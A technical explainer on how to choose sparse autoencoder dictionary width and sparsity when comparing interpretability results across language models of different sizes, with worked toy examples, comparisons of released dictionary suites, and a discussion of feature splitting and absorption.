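# Choosing sparse autoencoder width and sparsity for comparisons across model sizes

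## Sparse autoencoders and the two settings that must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to re-express the internal activity of a larger one, the *subject model*, which here is a language model. At each layer, the subject model produces a vector of numbers, the *activation*, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The length of that vector is the model's *hidden size*, $d$. The autoencoder turns each activation into a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, its *dictionary*. Researchers then look at which text makes each direction active and try to say what it stands for. Whoever trains the autoencoder must choose how long the dictionary is and how many of its entries may be active on a token. Neither setting has a standard value, and there is no agreed rule for how either should change as the subject model gets bigger.

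### Why decompose activations at all

Studying a model's neurons one by one mostly fails, because a single neuron is often active in unrelated contexts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is *superposition*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a network representing more features than it has neurons, with each feature assigned a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

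More concepts can fit than there are dimensions if the concepts are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two concepts stored in one number. The first concept adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each is present independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$. For $p = 0.01$, this method recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each concept. The best linear method recovers at most 50 percent, however rare the concepts are, so reading them back accurately takes a nonlinear step.

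A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to a real model, where nobody knows the directions in advance. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's abstract, it decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. These features are candidates for the model's concepts, but the researchers chose how many directions to look for, so the count doesn't show that the model has that many concepts.

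### The encoder and the decoder

An autoencoder has two halves. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output $f(x)$ has $n$ non-negative entries. The decoder multiplies each entry by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds everything up to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each of the $n$ units is called a *latent*. Its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually of length 1, is the latent's direction, and its entry in $f(x)$ is the latent's activation on that token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latent" to the older "feature" because the learned directions may or may not match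 the concepts that the subject model uses.

The number of latents $n$ is the dictionary's *width*, and $n/d$ is its *expansion factor*. The average number of latents active on a token is *L0*, or $k$ when the design fixes the number.

Reconstruction error alone cannot determine the right width and sparsity, because each setting has an extreme at which the error vanishes but the dictionary is useless. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$. An infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could also reconstruct perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would capture no structure.

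### Three ways to set sparsity

Suppose a toy dictionary has $d = 2$ and $n = 4$, with latents pointing right $(1,0)$, up $(0,1)$, left $(-1,0)$ and down $(0,-1)$, and the encoder uses these same directions with no bias. The activation $x = (3, -0.5)$ gets the scores 3, −0.5, −3 and 0.5. A ReLU replaces the negative scores with zero, leaving "right" at 3 and "down" at 0.5. The decoder adds $3 \cdot (1,0)$ and $0.5 \cdot (0,-1)$ and recovers $x$ exactly with two active latents. To reduce this to one active latent, the trainer has three main options.

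Bricken and colleagues kept the ReLU and added an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. In the toy case, lowering an active latent by $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared error and subtracts $\lambda s$ from the penalty, so the total loss is lowest when $s = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, every active latent falls by 0.5. "Down" disappears, as intended, but "right" also falls to 2.5. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) object to this shrinkage in *Jumping Ahead*, because the penalty acts on how strongly latents are active when the aim was only to limit how many are. The trainer also can't set L0 directly and must find the right $\lambda$ by trial and error.

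Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This makes L0 exactly $k$ without a penalty, but every token gets the same $k$, whether the text is simple or complicated. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the average number of scores kept per token across a batch and lets the number vary from one token to the next.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, so in the toy case a latent is worth keeping when removing it would raise the squared error by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 1 and the "down" latent is dropped. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.32 and both latents stay active. Counting active latents gives no gradient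 for training the thresholds, so the method uses an approximate gradient from scores close to a threshold.

| Method | Setting | "Right" | "Down" | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | none | 3 | 0.5 | (3, −0.5) | 0 |
| ReLU with L1 | λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0 | (2.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| TopK | k = 1 | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU | λ = 1 | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) | 0.25 |

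A coefficient is awkward for comparisons because it weighs a count of latents against an error whose size depends on the scale of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation norms vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites of a model, so they rescale activations before training to give one $\lambda$ roughly the same effect everywhere. Penalizing distance from a target L0 addresses the problem more directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the form $\lambda\,(\text{L0}/\text{L0}_{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train with a similar quadratic penalty in *Gemma Scope 2*. With a target, JumpReLU controls L0 almost as well as TopK does, while the number of active latents still varies by token.

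### What researchers measure afterwards

A latent's *firing frequency* is the share of tokens on which it is active. The frequencies of all latents sum to L0, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the width $n$. At an L0 of 100, the average is 0.61 percent for a width of 16,384 and 0.04 percent for a width of 262,144. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats raw L0 as not comparable across widths and also reports L0 as a share of width. However, adding latents that almost never fire lowers this share without changing what happens on a typical token.

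Averages also don't show the extremes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a few latents, under 0.06 percent of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, fire on more than a tenth of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues eliminated such latents by adding a penalty on frequent firing, so whether a dictionary has them depends partly on how it was trained.

At the other extreme, *dead latents* never or almost never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues do so if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90 percent of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7 percent in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and used countermeasures. They also cite a dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million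 were alive. Two dictionaries of equal width can therefore have quite different numbers of working latents.

The usual measure of reconstruction error is the *fraction of variance unexplained*,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and the averages run over tokens. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. If the mean in the toy example is zero, the TopK error of 0.25 on a vector of squared length 9.25 comes to about 2.7 percent for that token.

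FVU is often not comparable across models, even though it divides by the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in many models a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. Dictionaries reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so FVU can be low even when much of the remaining variance is unexplained. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remainder is close to $\text{FVU}/(1-w)$. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the remainder unexplained. The share $w$ was 96.4 percent in Pythia-1.4B and 78.1 percent in Gemma-2-2B, so an FVU of 0.02 in both models would leave roughly 56 percent of the remainder unexplained in Pythia and 9 percent in Gemma.

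*Delta loss* measures damage to the subject model's behavior as the rise in its prediction loss when researchers replace the true activation with $\hat{x}$. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at different sites within a layer, but consistently higher delta loss in the residual stream, the running sum through which layers pass information on. Even when measured correctly, delta loss is hard to judge as large or small. When Gao and colleagues put their largest dictionary into GPT-4, it scored 98.2 percent on a scale where zeroing out the activation counts as 0, but the resulting loss matched that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

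### Why two dictionaries cannot match on everything

Comparing a small model with a large one requires a dictionary for each. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists hidden sizes of 1,152 for Gemma 3 1B and 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B, a ratio of about 4.7. If the smaller model's dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, the larger model's dictionary could match it in several ways.

| Dictionary | n | n/d | L0 | L0/d | L0/n |
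|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 14.2 | 100 | 8.7% | 0.61% |
| Gemma 3 27B, same n and L0 | 16,384 | 3.0 | 100 | 1.9% | 0.61% |
| Gemma 3 27B, same n/d and L0 | 76,459 | 14.2 | 100 | 1.9% | 0.13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, same n/d and L0/d | 76,459 | 14.2 | 467 | 8.7% | 0.61% |

Each row is a reasonable reading of "the same settings". McDougall and colleagues offer widths and L0 targets that fit the second row. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) has the same problem in another model family. It matches dictionary size and sparsity across Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, but the 9B model has twice the hidden size, so its dictionary has half the expansion factor.

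The table has no column for reconstruction error because nobody can set it directly. The trainer chooses two settings per dictionary and can use them to match two quantities, but can't also control the others. Gao and colleagues found that with $k$ held at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. Matching FVU at a fixed L0 would therefore require a wider dictionary on the larger model, though not necessarily one with a width of 76,459. Finding the right width requires training several dictionaries, and even then, as Delisle and Tan point out, equal FVU may not mean equal error.

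### Three questions that need different controls

How much this matters depends on the study's question. If the question is whether the larger model represents more concepts, the choice of widths can determine the answer. Equal widths give both counts the same ceiling, while equal expansion factors give the larger model 4.7 times as many latents regardless of what it represents. A fair count needs either widths at which neither model is near the ceiling, or a list of concepts drawn up beforehand and tested the same way in both models. The test should not rely on latents alone, because a missing latent is weak evidence of a missing concept. Shi and colleagues describe work on models trained on chess games in which the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on how well single latents pick out facts about the board, while linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations for each fact, scored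 0.98.

Two models could also represent equally many concepts without representing the same ones. Checking this requires pairing latents across dictionaries and comparing the match rate with a *seed baseline*, the agreement between two dictionaries trained on one model from different random starting points. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that on average only 47 to 63 percent of latents had a close counterpart in a second run. If half of the small model's latents have a partner in the large model, that could therefore be the highest match rate the method can produce.

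Both models may also have a concept but represent it differently, for instance with one latent in the small model and several narrower ones in the large. A wider dictionary can produce the same change within a single model (feature splitting), so the control is to vary width and L0 inside each model and see whether the difference survives. Claims about what a latent does to the model's output also need an intervention, such as deleting the latent and measuring the effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for latents that fire on a single vocabulary item, across six models and three families of dictionaries. The causal differences between dictionary families were larger than the effects of scale within a family. A study that took its small-model dictionary from one family and its large-model dictionary from another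 could easily mistake a difference between training recipes for an effect of model size.

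## What released suites hold fixed as the model grows

A *suite* is a published set of dictionaries that one team trained in much the same way on many layers of one or more models. Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so a researcher who wants to compare a small model with a large one will often start from a suite. Taking both dictionaries from one suite removes differences between training recipes, but it also limits the researcher to that suite's widths and L0s. Whatever the suite's builders held fixed across model sizes becomes part of the comparison.

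Google has released two suites for its open Gemma models. Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) covers Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues, released December 2025) covers Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven of the team's models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate Alibaba group, covers the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) contains 256 dictionaries, all trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

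In the table, K means 1,024, so 64K and 128K are the widths some papers write as 65K and 131K. A dash means the builders' description of training gives no figure.

| Suite | Subject model | d | Width n | n/d | L0 or k | Training tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M | 26, 102, 410, 1,638 | 10 to 150 | – | all or four |
| | Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | same | 14, 57, 228, 910 | same | – | all or four |
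| | Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | same | 6.4, 26, 102, 410 | same | – | all or four |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | same | 4.3, 17, 68, 273 | same | – | all or four |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | same | 3.0, 12, 49, 195 | same | – | all or four |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50, 100 | – | all |
| | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 64K | 16 | 50, 100 | – | all |
| | Qwen3.5-27B (instruct) | 5,120 | 80K | 16 | 50, 100 | – | all |
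| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32K | 16 | 50 | – | all |
| | same two models | 2,048 | 128K | 64 | 100 | – | all |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16K, 64K | 7.1, 28.4 | varies | 4, 8 billion | all |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16K, 128K | 4.6, 36.6 | varies | 4, 8 billion | all |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 128K | 28.4 | varies | 8 billion | three |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32K, 128K | 8, 32 | 50 | – | all |
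| Qwen3-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 16K, 64K | 8, 32 | 80, 160 | 5 billion | all |
| | Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 16K | 6.4 | 80 | 7 billion | all |
| | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 64K | 16 | 160 | 9 billion | first nine |

The expansion factors apply to dictionaries for the residual stream and for the output of the MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer), because those vectors have length $d$. Google's attention dictionaries decompose the joined outputs of a layer's attention heads, which can have a different length. *head_dim in config*, a discussion thread about Gemma 3 270M, gives a hidden size of 640 and a head size of 256. Since 640 is not a multiple of 256, the joined vector must have a different length, and the expansion factor at that site isn't 26.

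### One width for every model

McDougall and colleagues offer the same widths and L0 targets for all five sizes of Gemma 3. Every layer has autoencoders with widths of 16K and 256K and targets of 10 and 100. Four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth, have all four widths with targets of 10, 50 and 150, although only the residual stream has the 1M width.

The hidden size grows 8.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest. At a fixed width of 16K, the expansion factor therefore falls from about 26 to 3. Similarly, a fixed L0 of 100 falls from 15.6 percent of the hidden size to 1.9 percent.

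A rough calculation shows how that share affects the error in measuring a single latent. Suppose 100 latents are active at equal strength in random directions. Measuring one of them with a dot product also picks up a little of all the others, so the error is typically about $\sqrt{\text{L0}/d}$ relative to the signal. That is 0.40 at a hidden size of 640 and 0.14 at 5,376. Trained directions aren't random and encoders can correct for some of the overlap, so the real errors will differ, but the same L0 clearly causes much more overlap between active latents in the small model.

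Fixed width makes sense if small and large models represent about the same number of concepts. This could be roughly true if the concepts come mostly from the training text and that text is similar across models. A weaker justification is that the width is a fixed limit, and the goal is to find the 16K directions that best summarize each model. A concept missing from the larger model's dictionary may then have been left out only to make room for a more useful one. McDougall and colleagues don't explain in their paper why the widths stay the same.

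The number of weights is a plausible reason for not scaling width with the model. A dictionary with $n$ latents, trained on $d$-dimensional activations, has about $2nd$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. With 1M latents, the dictionary for one layer of the 270M model has 1.3 billion weights, about five times as many as the model itself. Keeping the same expansion factor at 27B would take 8.8 million latents and 95 billion weights per layer.

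Users of the four-layer subset don't have to follow the fixed-width rule, because its widths go up in steps of four. The hidden size of the 4B model is exactly four times that of the 270M model, so 16K latents on the 270M and 64K on the 4B give the same expansion factor. The 1B and 27B models nearly match on two ratios at once:

| Dictionary | n | L0 target | n/d | L0/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 64K | 10 | 57 | 0.87% |
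| Gemma 3 27B, same width and L0 | 64K | 10 | 12 | 0.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B, similar ratios | 256K | 50 | 49 | 0.93% |

A researcher could compare the 1B dictionary with both 27B dictionaries to see whether the finding depends on the rule. The same check isn't possible for the smallest and largest models, because even their closest expansion factors differ by a factor of 1.9. It also isn't possible with the all-layer dictionaries, whose two widths differ by a factor of 16.

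The four-layer subset also includes the repeat runs with different random seeds needed to measure a seed baseline, but McDougall and colleagues provide them for only one combination of width and L0. Anyone who uses another combination has to assume that the baseline also applies there or train the repeats themselves.

### What the L0 labels leave open

The L0 figures in the paper are targets, and the released files have labels instead of numbers. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the 4B instruct dictionaries, defines "small" as an L0 of 10 to 20, "medium" as 30 to 60 and "large" as 60 to 150. The paper's targets fit these ranges, with 10 as small, 50 as medium, and 100 and 150 as large. Two dictionaries with the same label can still differ in L0, by up to a factor of two for "medium" and 2.5 for "large".

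If a "medium" dictionary had an L0 of 30 for the 1B model and 60 for the 27B, a comparison between them would vary both L0 and the model. The exact L0 is easy to check in each dictionary's configuration file, but pages for browsing latents don't always show it. Neuronpedia's *53-GEMMASCOPE-2-RES-16K*, a page for browsing a 27B dictionary, lists the sparsity only as "l0_medium".

For most uses of the 4B dictionaries, Google recommends a medium L0 and a width of 64K or 256K. Those widths are 26 and 102 times the 4B model's hidden size, but would be only 12 and 49 times the 27B model's.

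### One expansion factor for every dense model

The Qwen team made width proportional to hidden size in *Qwen-Scope*. Each dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, gets 16 latents per dimension. This makes sense if the number of concepts grows in proportion to hidden size. In its description of training, the team mentions the scaling but gives no reason for it or for the number 16.

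L0 does not grow with the model. Every dense model has dictionaries with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. At $k = 100$, the average latent is active on 0.31 percent of tokens when the hidden size is 2,048 and on 0.12 percent when it is 5,120. The settings alone make the larger model's latents active 2.5 times less often on average, and someone reading through them could easily conclude that the larger model has more specialized concepts.

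Rarer latents also get fewer training examples. Over $T$ training tokens, the average latent is active $T \cdot \text{L0}/n$ times. With equal training data, the average latent in the 27B dictionary would get 2.5 times fewer examples than the average latent in the 2B dictionary, so it may be less well trained. Fixed width avoids this problem because the average number of examples per latent stays the same in every model.

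The Qwen team trained the 27B dictionaries on the instruct version of Qwen3.5-27B, while all the other dictionaries in the suite come from base models. A comparison between 9B and 27B therefore varies instruction tuning as well as model size.

It's not clear how much mixing base and instruct models affects a comparison across sizes. Lieberum and colleagues inserted dictionaries from base Gemma 2 9B into its instruct version, and the loss rose almost as little as with dictionaries trained on the instruct version. The base dictionaries did leave a larger fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that hardly affect next-token prediction. If so, using the instruct version would barely affect a comparison of delta loss but could distort a count of latents. Comparing the 2B and 9B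 base models is safer, although the hidden size of the 9B model is only about 1.6 times that of the 2B.

Two of the subject models are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many alternative subnetworks and send each token through only a few, so Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. For every layer of these models, the Qwen team released one dictionary with 32K latents and $k = 50$ and another with 128K latents and $k = 100$, which was meant to capture finer-grained structure. Because width and L0 change together, a difference between the two dictionaries can't be attributed to either one alone.

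The narrower of these dictionaries are useful for comparing model sizes. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a hidden size of 2,048 and dictionaries with 32K latents and $k = 50$, so they match on $n$, $n/d$, L0, L0/$d$ and L0/$n$. The same is true of Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. No other models in the table that differ this much in size match on all five. The comparison still mixes size with architecture, since only one model in each pair is dense. The reconstruction errors may also differ.

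### Suites that mix rules

Gemma Scope follows the fixed-width rule for its narrow dictionaries, which have 16K latents on every layer of both the 2B and 9B models. Its wider dictionaries look more like fixed expansion, with 64K latents for the 2B model and 128K for the 9B and 27B, giving expansion factors of 28.4, 36.6 and 28.4. Multiplying each hidden size by 32 and rounding to the nearest power of two gives these widths, but that may be a coincidence, since Lieberum and colleagues don't explain the choice in their main text. They come closest when they say that better reconstruction seems to favor the widest practical dictionary, but they add that wide dictionaries may use their extra latents to split latents that narrower dictionaries already have.

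Training length varies with width in this suite. The 16K dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1M ones on 16 billion and all others on 8 billion. Comparing two models at the same width therefore keeps dictionary training length equal, but comparing 16K with 128K inside the 9B model changes it along with the width.

The 2B and 27B models happen to allow a clean test of both width rules. The 27B's hidden size is exactly twice the 2B's, and Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of several additional widths at layer 12 of the 2B model. Researchers can therefore compare a 128K dictionary from layer 22 of the 27B with two 2B dictionaries, one with the same width and one with the same expansion factor. All three come from the middle of their model and were trained on 8 billion tokens.

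L0 is harder to match. Lieberum and colleagues set sparsity through the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, and the resulting L0s don't line up across models:

| Dictionary | Average L0s available |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 64K, layer 5 | 17, 29, 53, 105, 211 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct, 128K, layer 31 | 13, 22, 37, 63, 109 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 128K, layer 34 | 21, 38, 72, 155, 333, 785 |

In the file listings for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* and *gemma-scope-27b-pt-res*, the third-sparsest dictionaries have L0s of 53, 37 and 72, respectively. Choosing dictionaries by sparsity rank therefore doesn't match their L0, which has to be checked for every pair. The dictionaries come from layers at different depths, so the listings don't show whether model size caused the differences.

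The Qwen3-Instruct suite follows no consistent rule. The 1.7B and 4B models share a width of 16K with an L0 of 80, and the 1.7B and 8B models share a width of 64K with an L0 of 160, but the 4B and 8B models have no combination of width and L0 in common. Training data also grows with the model, from 5 to 7 to 9 billion tokens, and the 8B dictionaries cover only the first nine layers of the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues describe training as computationally expensive and plan to cover the remaining 8B layers, but they don't explain the combinations. Their paper's comparison of suites is a poor reference for widths because it omits the 1M dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2 and the 128K dictionaries of Qwen-Scope.

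Llama Scope covers only one model size, so comparing sizes requires dictionaries from another suite. He, Shu and colleagues trained two widths, partly because studies of feature splitting need more than one, and used $k = 50$ for both. On expansion factor alone, the best small-model match is the Qwen3-Instruct suite, whose 1.7B dictionaries also have factors of 8 and 32. But their L0 is 80 or 160 instead of 50, and the model family, training text and activation function also differ. Cho and colleagues found that dictionary families differ more than model sizes do, so matching the expansion factor does not justify these other differences.

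Even the published error figures can't be compared directly across suites. In Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues calculate explained variance by dividing the squared error by $\lVert x \rVert^2$, whereas FVU first subtracts the mean activation from $x$. Leaving the mean in makes the divisor larger whenever the mean isn't zero, so the same reconstruction can look better in the Llama Scope figures than in another suite's.

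### How cost limits the choices

Building Gemma Scope took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues report that each batch of 4,096 tokens takes 45 milliseconds for a 128K dictionary on eight of Google's TPU chips, so 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. The suite covers three sites in each of the 9B model's 42 layers, with several sparsity levels at each site.

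The stored data are activations, so storage depends on the model's hidden size and not on dictionary width. At 4 bytes per entry, 8 billion tokens take about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer of the 9B model. The same arithmetic gives roughly 18 pebibytes for all layers and sites of the 27B model, slightly more than the 17 that Lieberum and colleagues give for the 2B and 9B models together. They trained 27B dictionaries at only three layers and one site. Storage would have been a good reason for this limit, though they don't say it was the reason.

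Storing activations reduces the compute needed to train several dictionaries at the same site, and Lieberum and colleagues say they valued being able to vary sparsity and retrain at will. He, Shu and colleagues instead generated activations during training, which they say makes it possible to train dictionaries for an 8B model on a single GPU. But each additional width at a site then requires generating the activations again, which may be why Llama Scope has only one value of $k$.

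The number of weights in a dictionary grows with $d$ under fixed width and with $d^2$ under fixed expansion. In Qwen-Scope, a dictionary for one layer has 134 million weights for the 2B model and 839 million for the 27B. Covering all 64 layers of the 27B at one value of $k$ takes about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model has. Dictionaries that span several layers grow even faster, with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries spanning every layer only for the 270M and 1B models.

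### Does either width rule fit the models?

The geometry of activation space gives little support to fixed expansion. He, Shu and colleagues estimate how crowded a space becomes when it holds $F$ random directions in $D$ dimensions. With a probability of about $1 - 2/F$, no two directions have a cosine similarity above

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}.$$

A similarity of 0 means that two directions are perpendicular, and 1 means that they are identical. For $D = 4{,}096$, quadrupling the number of directions from 32K to 128K raises the bound only slightly, from 0.174 to 0.186. When He, Shu and colleagues generated random directions, the largest similarity was well below the bound and rose only from 0.09 to 0.10.

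Solving the formula for $F$ gives $F = e^{\varepsilon^2 D/12}$, so doubling the hidden size at the same $\varepsilon$ squares the number of directions. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions would raise 32,768 directions to about a billion, while a fixed expansion factor would raise them to 65,536. Hidden size puts a tighter limit on how many concepts can be active together, because the interference calculated earlier depends on L0/$d$. The geometric case for increasing L0 with hidden size is therefore stronger than the case for increasing width, but Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope both keep their L0 settings the same across model sizes.

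However, the formula estimates how many directions would fit, and a trained model may use far fewer. Mixture-of-experts models are a more direct problem for fixed expansion, which gives Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 32K latents as Qwen3-1.7B because their hidden sizes are equal. The larger model has about 18 times as many parameters and probably represents more concepts, and the Qwen team added dictionaries four times as wide for it.

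The evidence against fixed width is somewhat ambiguous. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, which suggests that one width doesn't suit all model sizes. But they held $k$ at 32, so L0/$d$ fell as the models grew, and the additional latents may partly have made up for having too few active at once.

A narrow dictionary can miss specific features. In Llama Scope, the 128K dictionary for one layer has a latent that responds only to Brexit, while the most similar latent in the 32K dictionary covers historical movements in general. If 32K latents are too few to include one for Brexit in an 8B model, then 16K latents for Gemma 3 27B probably merge or leave out many features. If the smaller model's features also fill its dictionary, equal widths will hide any difference in the number of features the two models have.

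The two rules also tend to bias comparisons in opposite directions. If the larger model represents more concepts, fixed width makes its dictionary coarser than the small model's. Fixed expansion with an unchanged L0 makes the larger model's latents fire less often on average. A finding that larger models have more specialized latents is therefore more convincing when the dictionaries have equal width, and a finding that they have broader latents is more convincing when the expansion factors are equal.

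## Feature splitting and why latents change with width

Training a wider dictionary on the same activations changes the latents, even though the subject model stays the same. Some of the new latents represent concepts that the narrow dictionary missed, while others divide or recombine concepts it already had. This complicates comparisons across model sizes because researchers often train wider dictionaries on larger models, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra latents come from the model or from the width.

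### What feature splitting is

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wide dictionary replace one general latent in a narrow dictionary. Each specific latent activates on part of the text that activated the general one, and together they cover about the same text. Their directions also tend to be close to the general latent's direction.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic illustrated this with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token in base64 strings. With 4,096 latents there were three, one responding mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found readable text. With 16,384 latents there were many more base64 latents.

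The finer latents also affected the model's predictions differently. The digit latent gave other digits much less support as the next token. The researchers think this is because the tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The wider dictionary therefore seems to have captured a real difference in how the model treats letters and digits in base64.

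Latents can merge as well as split as a dictionary gets wider, so they don't always form a tree. Bricken and colleagues found this by linking latents with similar activations across widths. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a simpler case in GPT-2, where a dictionary with 768 latents has one for weekdays and a dictionary with 49,152 has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions. But they also found latents that cover several days, so even here the number of latents doesn't match the number of days.

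### Other ways to get a more specific latent

A wide dictionary can also represent a concept that the narrow one lacks. Bussmann and Leask's dictionary with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in their 768-latent dictionary responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two latents is only 0.35. To check that the narrow dictionary lacked the concept, they measured how much each dictionary's squared error rose on text where the "make sure" latent is active, compared with other text. It rose by 0.59 for the narrow dictionary and 0.29 for the wide one.

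Llama Scope also interprets the Brexit latent in its wider dictionary as a new concept. The evidence is weaker than in the "make sure" case because it comes from the latents' similarity and descriptions. If the narrower dictionary's historical-movements latent is active on text about Brexit, the Brexit latent could have split from it. The Brexit latent could also combine historical movements with a concept related to Britain. Measuring the narrower dictionary's error on text about Brexit would help show which interpretation is right.

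He et al. also say that the wide dictionary's latents are not merely linear combinations of the narrow one's. But the narrow dictionary's 32K directions almost certainly span the 4,096-dimensional space, so some combination of them would produce any direction. It is more useful to ask whether a combination of only a few narrow latents can produce a wide one.

If a few are enough, the new latent may be a *composition* of known concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a red triangle activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a red triangle activates only the "red triangle" latent. The second dictionary has 50 percent more latents but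 contains no new information.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent remains, with gaps, instead of disappearing. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which may fail to fire on "short" and "small" because latents for those words fire instead. A researcher who looks only at the text that activates the general latent will see nothing wrong and label it "starts with S".

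Chanin and colleagues, in *A Is for Absorption*, studied absorption using tokens' first letters because they could look up the correct letter for every token in the vocabulary. They tested many dictionaries and concluded that changing the width or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem. Absorption often accompanies composition. If a dictionary has latents for "red triangle", "red" and "triangle", the last two may no longer fire on red triangles.

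| Change | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "base64" | "base64 letters", "base64 digits", "base64 text" | The specific latents together cover the general latent's text |
| New concept | nothing close to "make sure" | "make sure" | Adding the latent to the narrow dictionary lowers its error |
| Composition | "red", "triangle" | "red triangle" | A few narrow-dictionary directions add up to the new one |
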